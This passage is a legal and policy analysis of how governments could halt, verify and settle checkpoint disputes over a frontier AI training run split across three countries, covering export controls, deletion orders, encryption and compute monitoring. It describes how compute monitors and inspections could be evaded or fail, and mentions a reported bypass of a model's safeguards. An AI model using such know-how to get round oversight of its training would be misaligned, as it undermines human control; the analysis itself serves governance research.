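Governments that attract data centers have reason to dislike this, because they may have set aside land and electricity for a site that another country's government can leave idle overnight. Four days after the June directive, Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, described Washington's "off switch" as an investment risk for Canadian provinces that were betting on data centers.

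In the Australian case, Justice Kennett wrote that countries ordinarily expect to decide for themselves what X may show to people on their territory. C could also object that it expects to decide what computing is done on its territory, particularly if its own officials had examined the run and found it safe.

This objection is strong against a worldwide order from B, which has no more right than C to decide for both of them. It is weaker against A, which is telling its own company to stop. C has no right to that company's business, just as it would have none if the developer ran out of money. C can partly protect itself by making the developer pay for the site even when it is idle, or by seeking customers from several countries.

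Host states have resisted conditions attached to exported technology before, with some success. In June 1982 the United States forbade companies in Europe to supply the Soviet Union with gas pipeline equipment that used American technology. European governments protested that this violated international law, and some told their companies to deliver. A Dutch court ordered the American-owned company Sensor Nederland to fulfill its contract, treating it as Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands. Washington lifted the restrictions in November. A developer's subsidiary in C could use the Dutch court's reasoning to contest an order from A.

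C could go further and pass a law against obeying foreign halt orders, as the EU did in 1996 with certain American sanctions. The developer would then have to break either C's law or A's.

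## Which state's order governs the checkpoints

After every site has stopped, the saved copies of the model remain, and each government involved may want to decide what happens to them. One complete copy is enough to run the day-40 model or resume training it, so an order that misses even one copy may achieve little.

### Five orders about a saved model

A state could order whoever holds a checkpoint to

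- preserve it, usually as evidence
- hand over a copy to officials
- stop using it, whether for training or for answering users
- delete it
- keep it in the country

A developer can often obey several of these orders at once. It can preserve a checkpoint, leave it unused and keep it where it is, and a government that wants time to investigate would probably order all three. An order to delete the checkpoint is harder to combine with the others because nobody can undo a deletion. The AI Kill Switch Act, the American bill of July 2026, would require a company to preserve the weights of a system it shuts down.

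Each order needs careful wording. Training overwrites the weights at every step, so an order to preserve the model does little at a running site until someone saves a snapshot. An order to delete the day-40 weights leaves it unclear whether the developer may keep the day-41 weights, which A and C made from them. Destroying every copy of an encrypted file's key has the same effect as deleting the file, and it doesn't require access to the disk.

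### Grounds for authority over a copy

The state where a copy of a checkpoint is stored has the strongest claim to it, because its officials can enter the building, seize the disks and order the operator to cooperate.

A state can also order a company under its jurisdiction to act on files the company controls abroad. In 1984 an American appeals court upheld a $1.8 million fine on the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, for being slow to produce records from its Cayman Islands branch. Congress applied the same idea to cloud providers in the CLOUD Act of 2018, though courts may still weigh a conflicting foreign law. In the example, this ground mostly favors A, because the developer's managers are there and can access every copy remotely.

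The origin of the technology is a more disputed basis for jurisdiction. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists four ways an item can fall under American export law: it is of American origin, comes from the United States, contains more than a small share of American content, or is the direct product of certain American technology or equipment. Jurisdiction of this kind is clearly grounded in American law and decades of practice, but other governments have never fully accepted that a country's law still applies to its products abroad.

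Ownership gives rights to a company rather than to a government. If the developer owns the model, its home state, A, can regulate the developer as the owner, but this adds little to the authority A already has over its own company. Ownership matters more in private disputes, for example if a partner in C has paid for a share of the model and asks a court there to stop the model's deletion. Courts usually decide who owns a physical object by the law of the place where it is, but they have no agreed rule for a file that exists in four countries.

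B might instead claim a right to every copy because its site has done 30% of the computing so far. International law gives B some support for regulating the training that took place on its territory, but no general rule extends that authority to the resulting file wherever it goes. Nor can anyone separate B's contribution from the rest, because every exchange mixed the three sites' work into the same weights.

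The closest thing to a test is the American content rule, under which a foreign-made item bound for most destinations is subject to American export law if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. Suppose B were the United States and officials measured content by share of computing, which no regulation requires. B's share would be 30% on day 40. If A and C kept training without B, that share would fall below 25% by day 52 and end at 12%. American authority over the model would lapse partway through the run, which suggests that computing is a poor measure of where a model comes from.

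The United States once claimed authority over model weights through the chips that produced them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) in effect treated a data center as a factory and the model as its product. Foreign-made weights fell under American law if the data center that produced them, or a major component of it, was equipment that the United States controlled. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) pointed out that a Chinese company would have needed an American license to give such a model to another Chinese company inside China.

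Under that rule, the United States could have claimed authority over the example model without being A, B or C. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The regulation of November 19, 2026 formally removed the control on weights and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### What weights are in law

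Legislators have written few rules for model weights, so lawyers fit the weights into older legal categories. The category affects which orders a state can make and who can object.

Model weights fit best under trade secret law, which in most countries covers information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. This law helps a developer against a thief or a disloyal employee, but less against a government. Even so, the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a US government order forcing disclosure may require compensation. Protection also ends if the secret gets out, which gives a developer good reason to resist a handover order from a government with poor security.

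Copyright is a poor fit for checkpoints because American law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture. Engineers choose the data and settings, but no human chooses the trillion numbers in a checkpoint. The EU's separate database right probably doesn't cover checkpoints, because the EU's highest court decided in 2004 that it protects investment in gathering existing material rather than in creating new data.

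The weights may still infringe other people's copyright, and a court could then order their destruction. Within one week of November 2025, two European courts disagreed about whether weights can infringe. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. Neither ruling was final. The place of training can also matter. In the London case, the claimant, Getty Images, dropped its complaint about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any of it had happened in Britain.

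Data protection authorities have had a similar disagreement. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said this depends on how easily someone could extract personal data from the particular model. The answer determines whether the GDPR covers keeping a checkpoint, as distinct from training it.

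It is also unclear whether weights are property in the way a disk is. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a contractor could not keep a customer's database as security for payment, because an electronic database isn't a physical thing. An unpaid operator in B would have the same difficulty with weights under English law. A British statute of 2025 lets courts recognize new kinds of digital property, but its drafters had in mind crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time, whereas several people can hold complete copies of the same weights.

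### American orders to delete models

Regulators have already made companies destroy trained models. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices.

In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy the data it had taken deceptively from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from it. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected illegally from children. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete models derived from images of its customers and to tell other companies that held such material to do the same.

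These orders bind the company, so the location of the disk makes little difference. They also cover models developed only partly from the unlawful data. If B copied that wording, its deletion order would cover every version that A and C trained after day 40, including the finished model. The Rite Aid order is also useful because developers often keep checkpoints on machines belonging to an operator or cloud company. Since 2006, Congress has expressly let the FTC act against foreign practices that cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involve important conduct there.

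The FTC's orders are weak precedents for a halt order, though, because they rest on the principle that a company shouldn't keep what it gained by breaking the law, and a developer whose run is merely dangerous may not have broken any. Most of the orders were settlements, so courts have hardly tested them. The models were also small and cheap to replace compared with one that has occupied tens of thousands of chips for 40 days. The European Data Protection Board accepted in a 2024 opinion that European regulators may also order the deletion of a model, but only on the ground that its developer processed personal data unlawfully.

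### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026

The American directive against two of Anthropic's models rested on export law, not on data or ownership. Its wording became public when Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a license to export or re-export either model to any country, transfer it within one, or release it to a "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that the requirement would last until further notice and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. A foreign person is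 anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States, so the requirement also covered releases to foreign persons inside the country.

This kind of notice, called an "is informed" letter, tells one company privately that it needs a license. It takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It also explains that the two names referred to one underlying model. Fable was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos went to a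 limited group with some safeguards removed.

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the license requirement applied to every country and every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported cyber capabilities gave the department a factual basis for concern, but calls the worldwide scope unprecedented.

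David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts unclear.

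Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models worldwide. Two weeks later the Commerce Department relaxed the order for Mythos alone. Its second letter let the organizations on an attached list use the model without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". DW adds that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including that it would look for security problems and deal with them proactively.

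No court decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion, an American legal software company that employs Canadian engineers in Canada, sued on June 23, saying it had instantly lost its developers' main tool (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the withdrawal (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

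Congress didn't settle the matter either. Four members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had needed no interagency review. He also said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts emergency export controls among the government's "blunt tools" and calls for a standard process with proportionate remedies.

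### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal dispute over the June letter is about the difference between having a model and using one. American export law treats the "release" of technology to a foreign person, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights, which would let them run the model without its developer.

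Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model's answer is not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology remains hidden. The essay also compares a model with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Mayer Brown says that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control.

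The government has two plausible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). The second, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, such as those containing the information needed to make a cyber weapon. But that would support a license requirement only for those answers, and the letter applied to the models as a whole.

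The Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has considered, would extend export controls to remote use. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by November, when BIS issued its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, and then regulated some remote use without it.

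The objections to the letter are persuasive for a chatbot but would help the example developer much less, because the letter concerned models already on sale, whereas B and C have the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, and the Harvard essay accepts that access to them is probably a release. Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for widely distributed software, but that exception would not apply to a secret, half-trained model.

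### Cutting the run at the border

If weights are controlled technology, sending them from a site in A to a site in C is an export, even though the same company runs the work at both. BIS's cloud opinions don't protect such a transfer, because they reason that a company renting out computing sends the customer no technology, while a training run spread across both sites sends weights between them.

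The training design determines what crosses the border. In reinforcement learning, the trainer sends complete new weights to the generating sites, which is the easiest case for a regulator. With data parallelism or DiLoCo, the sites send gradients or weight differences. These are useless on their own, but a site that has the previous weights can use them to produce the next version, so an official could reasonably call them information needed to develop the model. A pipeline sends activations, and the argument for controlling those is weaker because they reveal little about the sender's layers. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of the three.

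Suppose A is the United States and its government sends the developer a letter like Anthropic's, naming the model in training. The developer could apply for one license to cover all the exchanges, but it would have to stop them until it got an answer. If the letter also covered re-exports, B and C could not exchange updates with each other either. Each site would then keep its chips running and train its own complete copy of the model alone. A would finish the remaining 60 days' worth of training on day 160, B on day 240 and C on day 340.

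B or C could do less by controlling exports. If B banned transfers out of its territory, the run would lose B's updates, but A and C could keep exchanging theirs. If the synchronizer were in B, however, all the merged weights would come from there, and the ban would stop A and C from exchanging updates until the developer moved the synchronizer.

The withdrawn American control on weights applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a level the example run passes on day 97 of 100. For the first 96 days, the developer could have sent the weights anywhere without a license under this rule. The rule also exempted published weights, according to Mondaq, and unpublished models that had used less computing than the largest published one. An "is informed" letter has no computing threshold, so it would be more useful on day 40 than the withdrawn rule would have been.

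#### Encrypted transfers

Encryption can let the developer avoid some export restrictions. Under BIS regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets certain standards. End-to-end means the data stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody in between has the key. The sender also must not intentionally store the data in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The separate American rules on weapons technology have a similar exemption, under which data passing through a country over the internet don't count as stored there (JD Supra).

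Encryption clearly helps with a backup, since the developer could keep an encrypted checkpoint on a rented server in C and leave the key in A. It probably doesn't help with training, because C's chips have to decrypt the weights before they can compute with them, and giving a foreign person the key can itself require a license. The developer might argue that no foreign person ever sees the decrypted weights, because only the chips process them. That argument is untested, but it would be stronger with some recent chips that can keep data encrypted everywhere outside the processor.

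### European and Chinese limits on transfer

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data in the EU. It binds companies that provide cloud computing and similar services. If a foreign court or agency orders such a company to transfer data or give access to them, EU countries recognize the order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Where there is no agreement and obedience might break EU or national law, the company may comply only if the foreign legal system

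- requires such orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific
- lets the company object before a court
- allows that court to consider interests that EU law protects

The company must also hand over as little data as the request permits. The GDPR has a similar rule for personal data, so a handover order would face an obstacle whether or not the weights count as personal data.

If C were in the EU and its site belonged to a cloud operator, Article 32 would make it hard for B to get the weights from the operator. It would not protect the weights from C's own government or stop the developer from sending its own model abroad. Its main terms cover access and transfer, so they don't apply to a foreign order to delete the model. A developer that uses its own building for its own training isn't providing a cloud service, so Article 32 probably doesn't bind it.

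China's limits are broader. Its Data Security Law forbids any organization in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Violators can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The ban applies to both developers and operators. The law also requires a security assessment before anyone sends "important data" abroad, though under 2024 rules a company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have published a notice classifying the data that way.

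China keeps a catalog of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including ones for understanding a user's speech and requests. The catalog does not name model weights, but its wording is loose enough that officials could apply it to a language model. The rules cover exports through trade, investment or technical cooperation. It is unclear whether this includes a company exchanging updates between its own sites, so a developer in the middle of a run would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

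### Deletion, preservation and a ban on removal

On day 40 the three states give the developer conflicting orders. B orders it to delete every copy of the model, wherever it is. A orders it to preserve the model and the training records for an investigation. C forbids anyone to take a copy out of the country. The run uses DiLoCo, with a full copy of the model at each site. The developer keeps a backup on rented storage in a fourth country, D, which has given no order.

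| Copy | Where the orders collide | Who can enforce in practice |
|---|---|---|
| At the site in A | B requires deletion, A forbids it | A, through the site and the developer. B can only punish the developer in B |
| At the site in B | B requires deletion, A may forbid it | B, whose officials can wipe or seize the disks |
| At the site in C | B requires deletion, A may forbid it. C forbids only removal | C at the site, and A through the developer's remote access |
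| Backup in D | B requires deletion, A may forbid it | A, through the developer. D, if it chooses to act |

The word "may" matters because A's order can mean two things. If A wants every copy preserved, its order conflicts with B's everywhere. If A wants only one complete copy, the developer can keep the one in A and delete the others. C's order would allow this because deleting a file doesn't take it abroad, though C would probably change its order once it noticed. Keeping the copy in A would still violate B's order, so the developer can't fully comply with both A and B under any reading of the three orders.

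If B limited its order to copies in B, all three states could get what they asked for. A would have its copy, C's would stay in C, and B's would be deleted. A developer's lawyers would sensibly seek this compromise first.

A small problem would remain if A is investigating what happened in B, because wiping B's site would destroy the only copy of some evidence. The site has its own optimizer state, up to 83 minutes of training that it hasn't yet shared, and possibly the only copy of its logs. The developer could ask B for a few hours to send this material to A, but B may not want it to leave.

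Which instruction arrives first can also settle the question, because a preservation order cannot save a copy that B's officials have already wiped. A developer facing a deletion order would therefore do well to offer B an encrypted copy first, with a court holding the key. Nobody could use that copy, and a judge could decide later whether to destroy it.

C's ban harms the run more than the checkpoints. If it covers weight differences as well as complete copies, C can no longer send its updates to A. C could still receive A's updates, but that would help little, because DiLoCo needs both sites to start each round from the same merged weights. With B's site also stopped, A would train alone and finish on day 160. C's order, which appears to be a mild rule about storage, would therefore add more than a month to the 26-day delay caused by losing B.

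A has an advantage if the developer encrypts its stored checkpoints and keeps the keys in A. Officials who seize disks in B or C would then get files they can't read, and A can tell the developer not to hand over the keys. This does not protect weights in the memory of running chips, where they are usually unencrypted. C's officials could copy those weights by taking over the site before it shut down.

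The result is harsher if the developer divided the layers among the sites. With no backup, B's deletion order would destroy 32 of the 108 layers, and C's ban would keep the top 22 in C. A could preserve its own 54 layers and still not have a complete model. Sending them to C would not help, because the middle layers would still be missing. A backup in D would save the run, and the dispute between A and B would then be over that one file. B would have the best chance of reaching it if the storage company in D had its headquarters, or a large share of its customers, in B.

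## Stopping every site together and confirming it

If A, B and C all want the run to stop, each can order the site in its own territory to halt, so none needs authority over the others' territory. A can also order its own company to stop the run. But the three would have to agree on what counts as the run, when it must stop, what happens to the saved copies and when training may resume. Each would also want proof that the other two had complied, because a state that stops alone loses its part in the model without preventing the others from finishing it.

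### The terms of a joint halt

The sites do different work, so the three orders need a shared definition of the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The treaty comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, which they fear could cause human extinction. A joint order should also name the generation of attempts for reinforcement learning, which the treaty's definition could leave out.

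The orders must also treat the three sites as parts of one run. Under the draft treaty, chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or are networked to perform workloads together. The example's sites would meet the last condition even if their links were slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, instead groups scattered chips together if one entity controls them. That test is easier to dispute when a separate operator owns the site in B.

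The simplest way to stop all three sites at once is for A to order the developer to send a single stop command, while B and C order their sites to halt at the same hour. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because if A's site stopped an hour after the others, it would complete only another 0.02% of the planned computing.

The states also need a common rule for checkpoints. They could require every site to save the model at the same point, keep one sealed copy and not use any checkpoint. With DiLoCo, the natural point is just after an exchange, when all three sites have the same weights. Each government could then compute a digital fingerprint of its file and compare it with the others', without anyone sending the weights abroad. If the developer divided the model by layers, each state could instead keep only its own site's layers. No state could then resume training alone, as long as the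 complete backups were sealed too.

The condition for restarting is probably the hardest term to settle. If all three states must consent, any one of them can block the model indefinitely. If each may decide for itself, the first to lift its order gives its site a head start. The states could agree in advance on a test the model must pass and who runs it, and set a date when all the orders lapse unless the states renew them together.

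### Acting a week apart

Suppose that B stops its site on day 40, C on day 47 and A on day 54, and that the design lets the remaining sites continue.

| Day | Site that stops | Planned computing completed | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B | 40% | 70% |
| 47 | C | 44.9% | 50% |
| 54 | A | 48.4% | 0% |

The run gains 8.4 percentage points after the first order, as much as it would have gained in 8.4 days at full speed. Stopping the largest site first would have limited the gain to 4.9 points, so if the states can't act together, A should issue its order first.

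The delay also leaves three different models. B's last copy dates from day 40, C's from day 47 and A's from day 54. If investigators in B found no dangerous ability in their copy, that wouldn't show whether A's was safe.

If each order lasts 30 days, B's expires on day 70, C's on day 77 and A's on day 84. Every site is idle for 30 days, but all three are idle together for only 16. B's site could restart first, from weights 8.4 points behind A's. If A still forbade transfers, B's site would have to wait or train its older copy alone. The developer would probably discard the results of that solo training once A's newer version became available.

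### Evidence that a site has stopped

A halt is easiest to confirm if the whole site is off. The draft treaty requires a full shutdown whenever inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. But this cuts off any users the site serves, so the three states may prefer to forbid only this run. A busy site might then be doing something the order allows, such as answering users' questions or training a different model.

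| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | The chips are idle | What busy chips are doing | Ready for coarse checks |
| Traffic between sites | The sites no longer exchange updates | Whether a site is training alone | Ready for measuring volume, not for checking content |
| Job logs | What the operator recorded | Whether the records are true and complete | In use at cloud companies |
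| Inspectors on the premises | The machines are off or sealed | Which model running chips are training | Established in other fields |
| Reports from the chips | Which program, data and model the chips used | Whether someone has tampered with the chips | Years from dependable use |

#### Power use

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, B's roughly 8,100 chips would draw about 10.5 megawatts. If the meter fell almost to zero, B's site could not be training. A high reading is much less informative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that climate simulations and financial modeling can also use a lot of power, and that no published study has measured how often someone relying on power data alone would mistake such work for AI training.

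Baker and colleagues suggest putting sensors on the chips and comparing the readings with the work the operator declares. If the chips used more power or time than that work needs, inspectors would ask what else they were doing. Researchers still have to learn to predict how much power and time legitimate jobs need.

Such accounting could help even if it were inexact. The example run has 60 days of full-speed work left. If inspectors could explain all but 5% of the computing at the three sites, finishing the model with the unexplained 5% would take 1,200 days. The method is weaker against a short round of further training on the day-40 model, which might use less computing than the margin of error.

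#### Traffic between sites

If the sites exchange gradients at every step, the end of that traffic would be obvious. A run that uses DiLoCo sends much less data between sites, so its traffic is harder to distinguish from the company's other traffic. Kryś and colleagues think monitors could recognize a run divided among cloud companies from the volume and destinations of its data, but that this would be difficult unless the companies shared information. Even if traffic between the sites has stopped, that shows only that they aren't working together, because a site with a full copy of the model can train without the others.

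Inspectors would learn more from the traffic inside a site. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers so that a checker can compare it with the declared work. Operators could fit some versions to existing hardware, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Both sides would have to examine the taps, because the site's government would worry about spying and the inspectors about false readings.

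The draft treaty would also let inspectors restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than answering users does, so slower cables could leave a site able to serve users but not to train a large model. This would help prevent pre-training but do less to prevent a site from generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

#### Job logs

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such records as usable now. It also cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity. Those results came from cooperative settings, and accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. These classifiers also can't distinguish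 a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

The company under inspection writes the logs, so someone else has to check them. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the company says its chips were training another model, the checker repeats part of that training from one saved version to the next and sees whether the result roughly matches the company's. Researchers are still working on ways to detect false records that would pass this test.

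#### Inspectors on the premises

Inspectors can check that machines are off, seal them and install cameras. Scher and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. The United States also keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. So on-site inspection is familiar, though A, B and C would need inspectors who understand AI training.

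An inspector walking between the racks can't see which model the running chips are working on. Finding out requires access to the software, and the developer will worry about theft. The draft treaty would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site. It also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country.

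#### Reports from the chips

A chip could in principle sign a record of the program, data and model it used. If the chip reliably recorded all its work, these records would be the only evidence in the table that could directly show a busy site was not training the forbidden model. Baker and colleagues call for a chip that starts only with approved software and holds a secret key for signing its reports. They cite a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute that used related security features to test a model confidentially with Anthropic.

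They also expect current chips to be hackable. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of related technology. If the existing chips proved unsuitable, replacing all 27,000 in the example run at $30,000 each would cost $810 million. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, not for convincing a foreign government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that trustworthy metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

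#### Combining the evidence

For a halt in late 2026, governments would therefore depend mostly on meters, logs and inspectors. Baker and colleagues add interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on whether the people involved talk. A run spread across three countries has staff in all three who might notice if it continued.

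Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent checks because each could fail. If two checks each caught a violation 70% of the time and failed independently, both would miss it 9% of the time. They also warn that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, so excellent inspections in two of A, B and C can't make up for a poor one in the third.

### What the two proposals would do

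Under the draft treaty, states would report large runs to an international technical body before starting them. If the body saw worrying behavior, it could demand checkpoints and pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. One decision could apply to all three sites, and each state would enforce it at home. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so if A were the United States, its government could block a pause of its own company's run.

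The treaty bans new runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the example run does about that many every day, so it would already be illegal. If the treaty took effect on day 40, the half-trained model would probably count as an existing one. Further training would then be limited to 10²³ operations, which the run would use up in 2.4 hours.

The draft deals with work divided between countries most clearly in its rules on research, which require each state to prohibit its own part, even if a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article on training has no matching rule for adding up work done in different countries. That gap wouldn't help the example developer, because even C's site alone would pass 10²⁴ operations in five days.

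The draft is weakest if C refuses to join. Other states could deny it chips and impose sanctions, and as a last resort they could sabotage or attack its data centers. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat is necessary because one unrestrained project could endanger everyone. A government that doubts the danger is unlikely to accept that reasoning, and an attack could start a war over a run that might have been harmless. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

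Baker and colleagues list a halt among the rules their methods could verify, since further training would produce a new model whose history inspectors could examine. Their approach can cover a run in several countries only if every country that hosts large amounts of AI computing takes part. If the evidence were ambiguous, inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate further or demand a temporary pause of the chips in question. Baker and colleagues propose no treaty and leave open who would do the checking.

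### What governments have agreed

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an AI incident channel with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. As reported, these arrangements are for exchanging information and don't oblige either government to halt a training run or admit the other's inspectors.

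If A and B were the United States and China, officials could use the channel to warn each other about the run and agree on an hour to stop it. Each government would still need its own legal powers, and the arrangement would not include C. Scher and colleagues describe six stages toward their treaty. The second includes secure channels between the two governments and advance notice of large training runs, and the third includes negotiations on binding limits.

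### Whether spreading a run weakens control

Kryś and colleagues warn that new training methods could make runs harder to detect and shut down. When a run has only one developer, the main concern is detection, because the developer could split the work among several cloud providers. They still expect the largest companies to keep leading.

Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Governments can track chip purchases by the few companies able to train frontier models, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing. Even a run split across sites needs data centers too big to hide, and sometimes new fiber that is just as hard to conceal. Transformer adds that a shift to reinforcement learning could weaken this argument.

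Larger sites are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with the equivalent of around 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A's site, with about 13,500 chips, is above the higher figure, while B's and C's are below it. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 9,000 chips a year later and 3,000 the year after, spread over any number of sites. Partly for this reason, their draft would restrict research on distributed training that could take place outside monitored sites. This restriction might cover some future work on methods like DiLoCo.

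Heim and Pilz are probably right, for now, that governments can find the sites of a frontier run. But in the example, all three governments already know where the sites are. Their difficulty is getting three authorities to act on the same day and believe one another afterwards.
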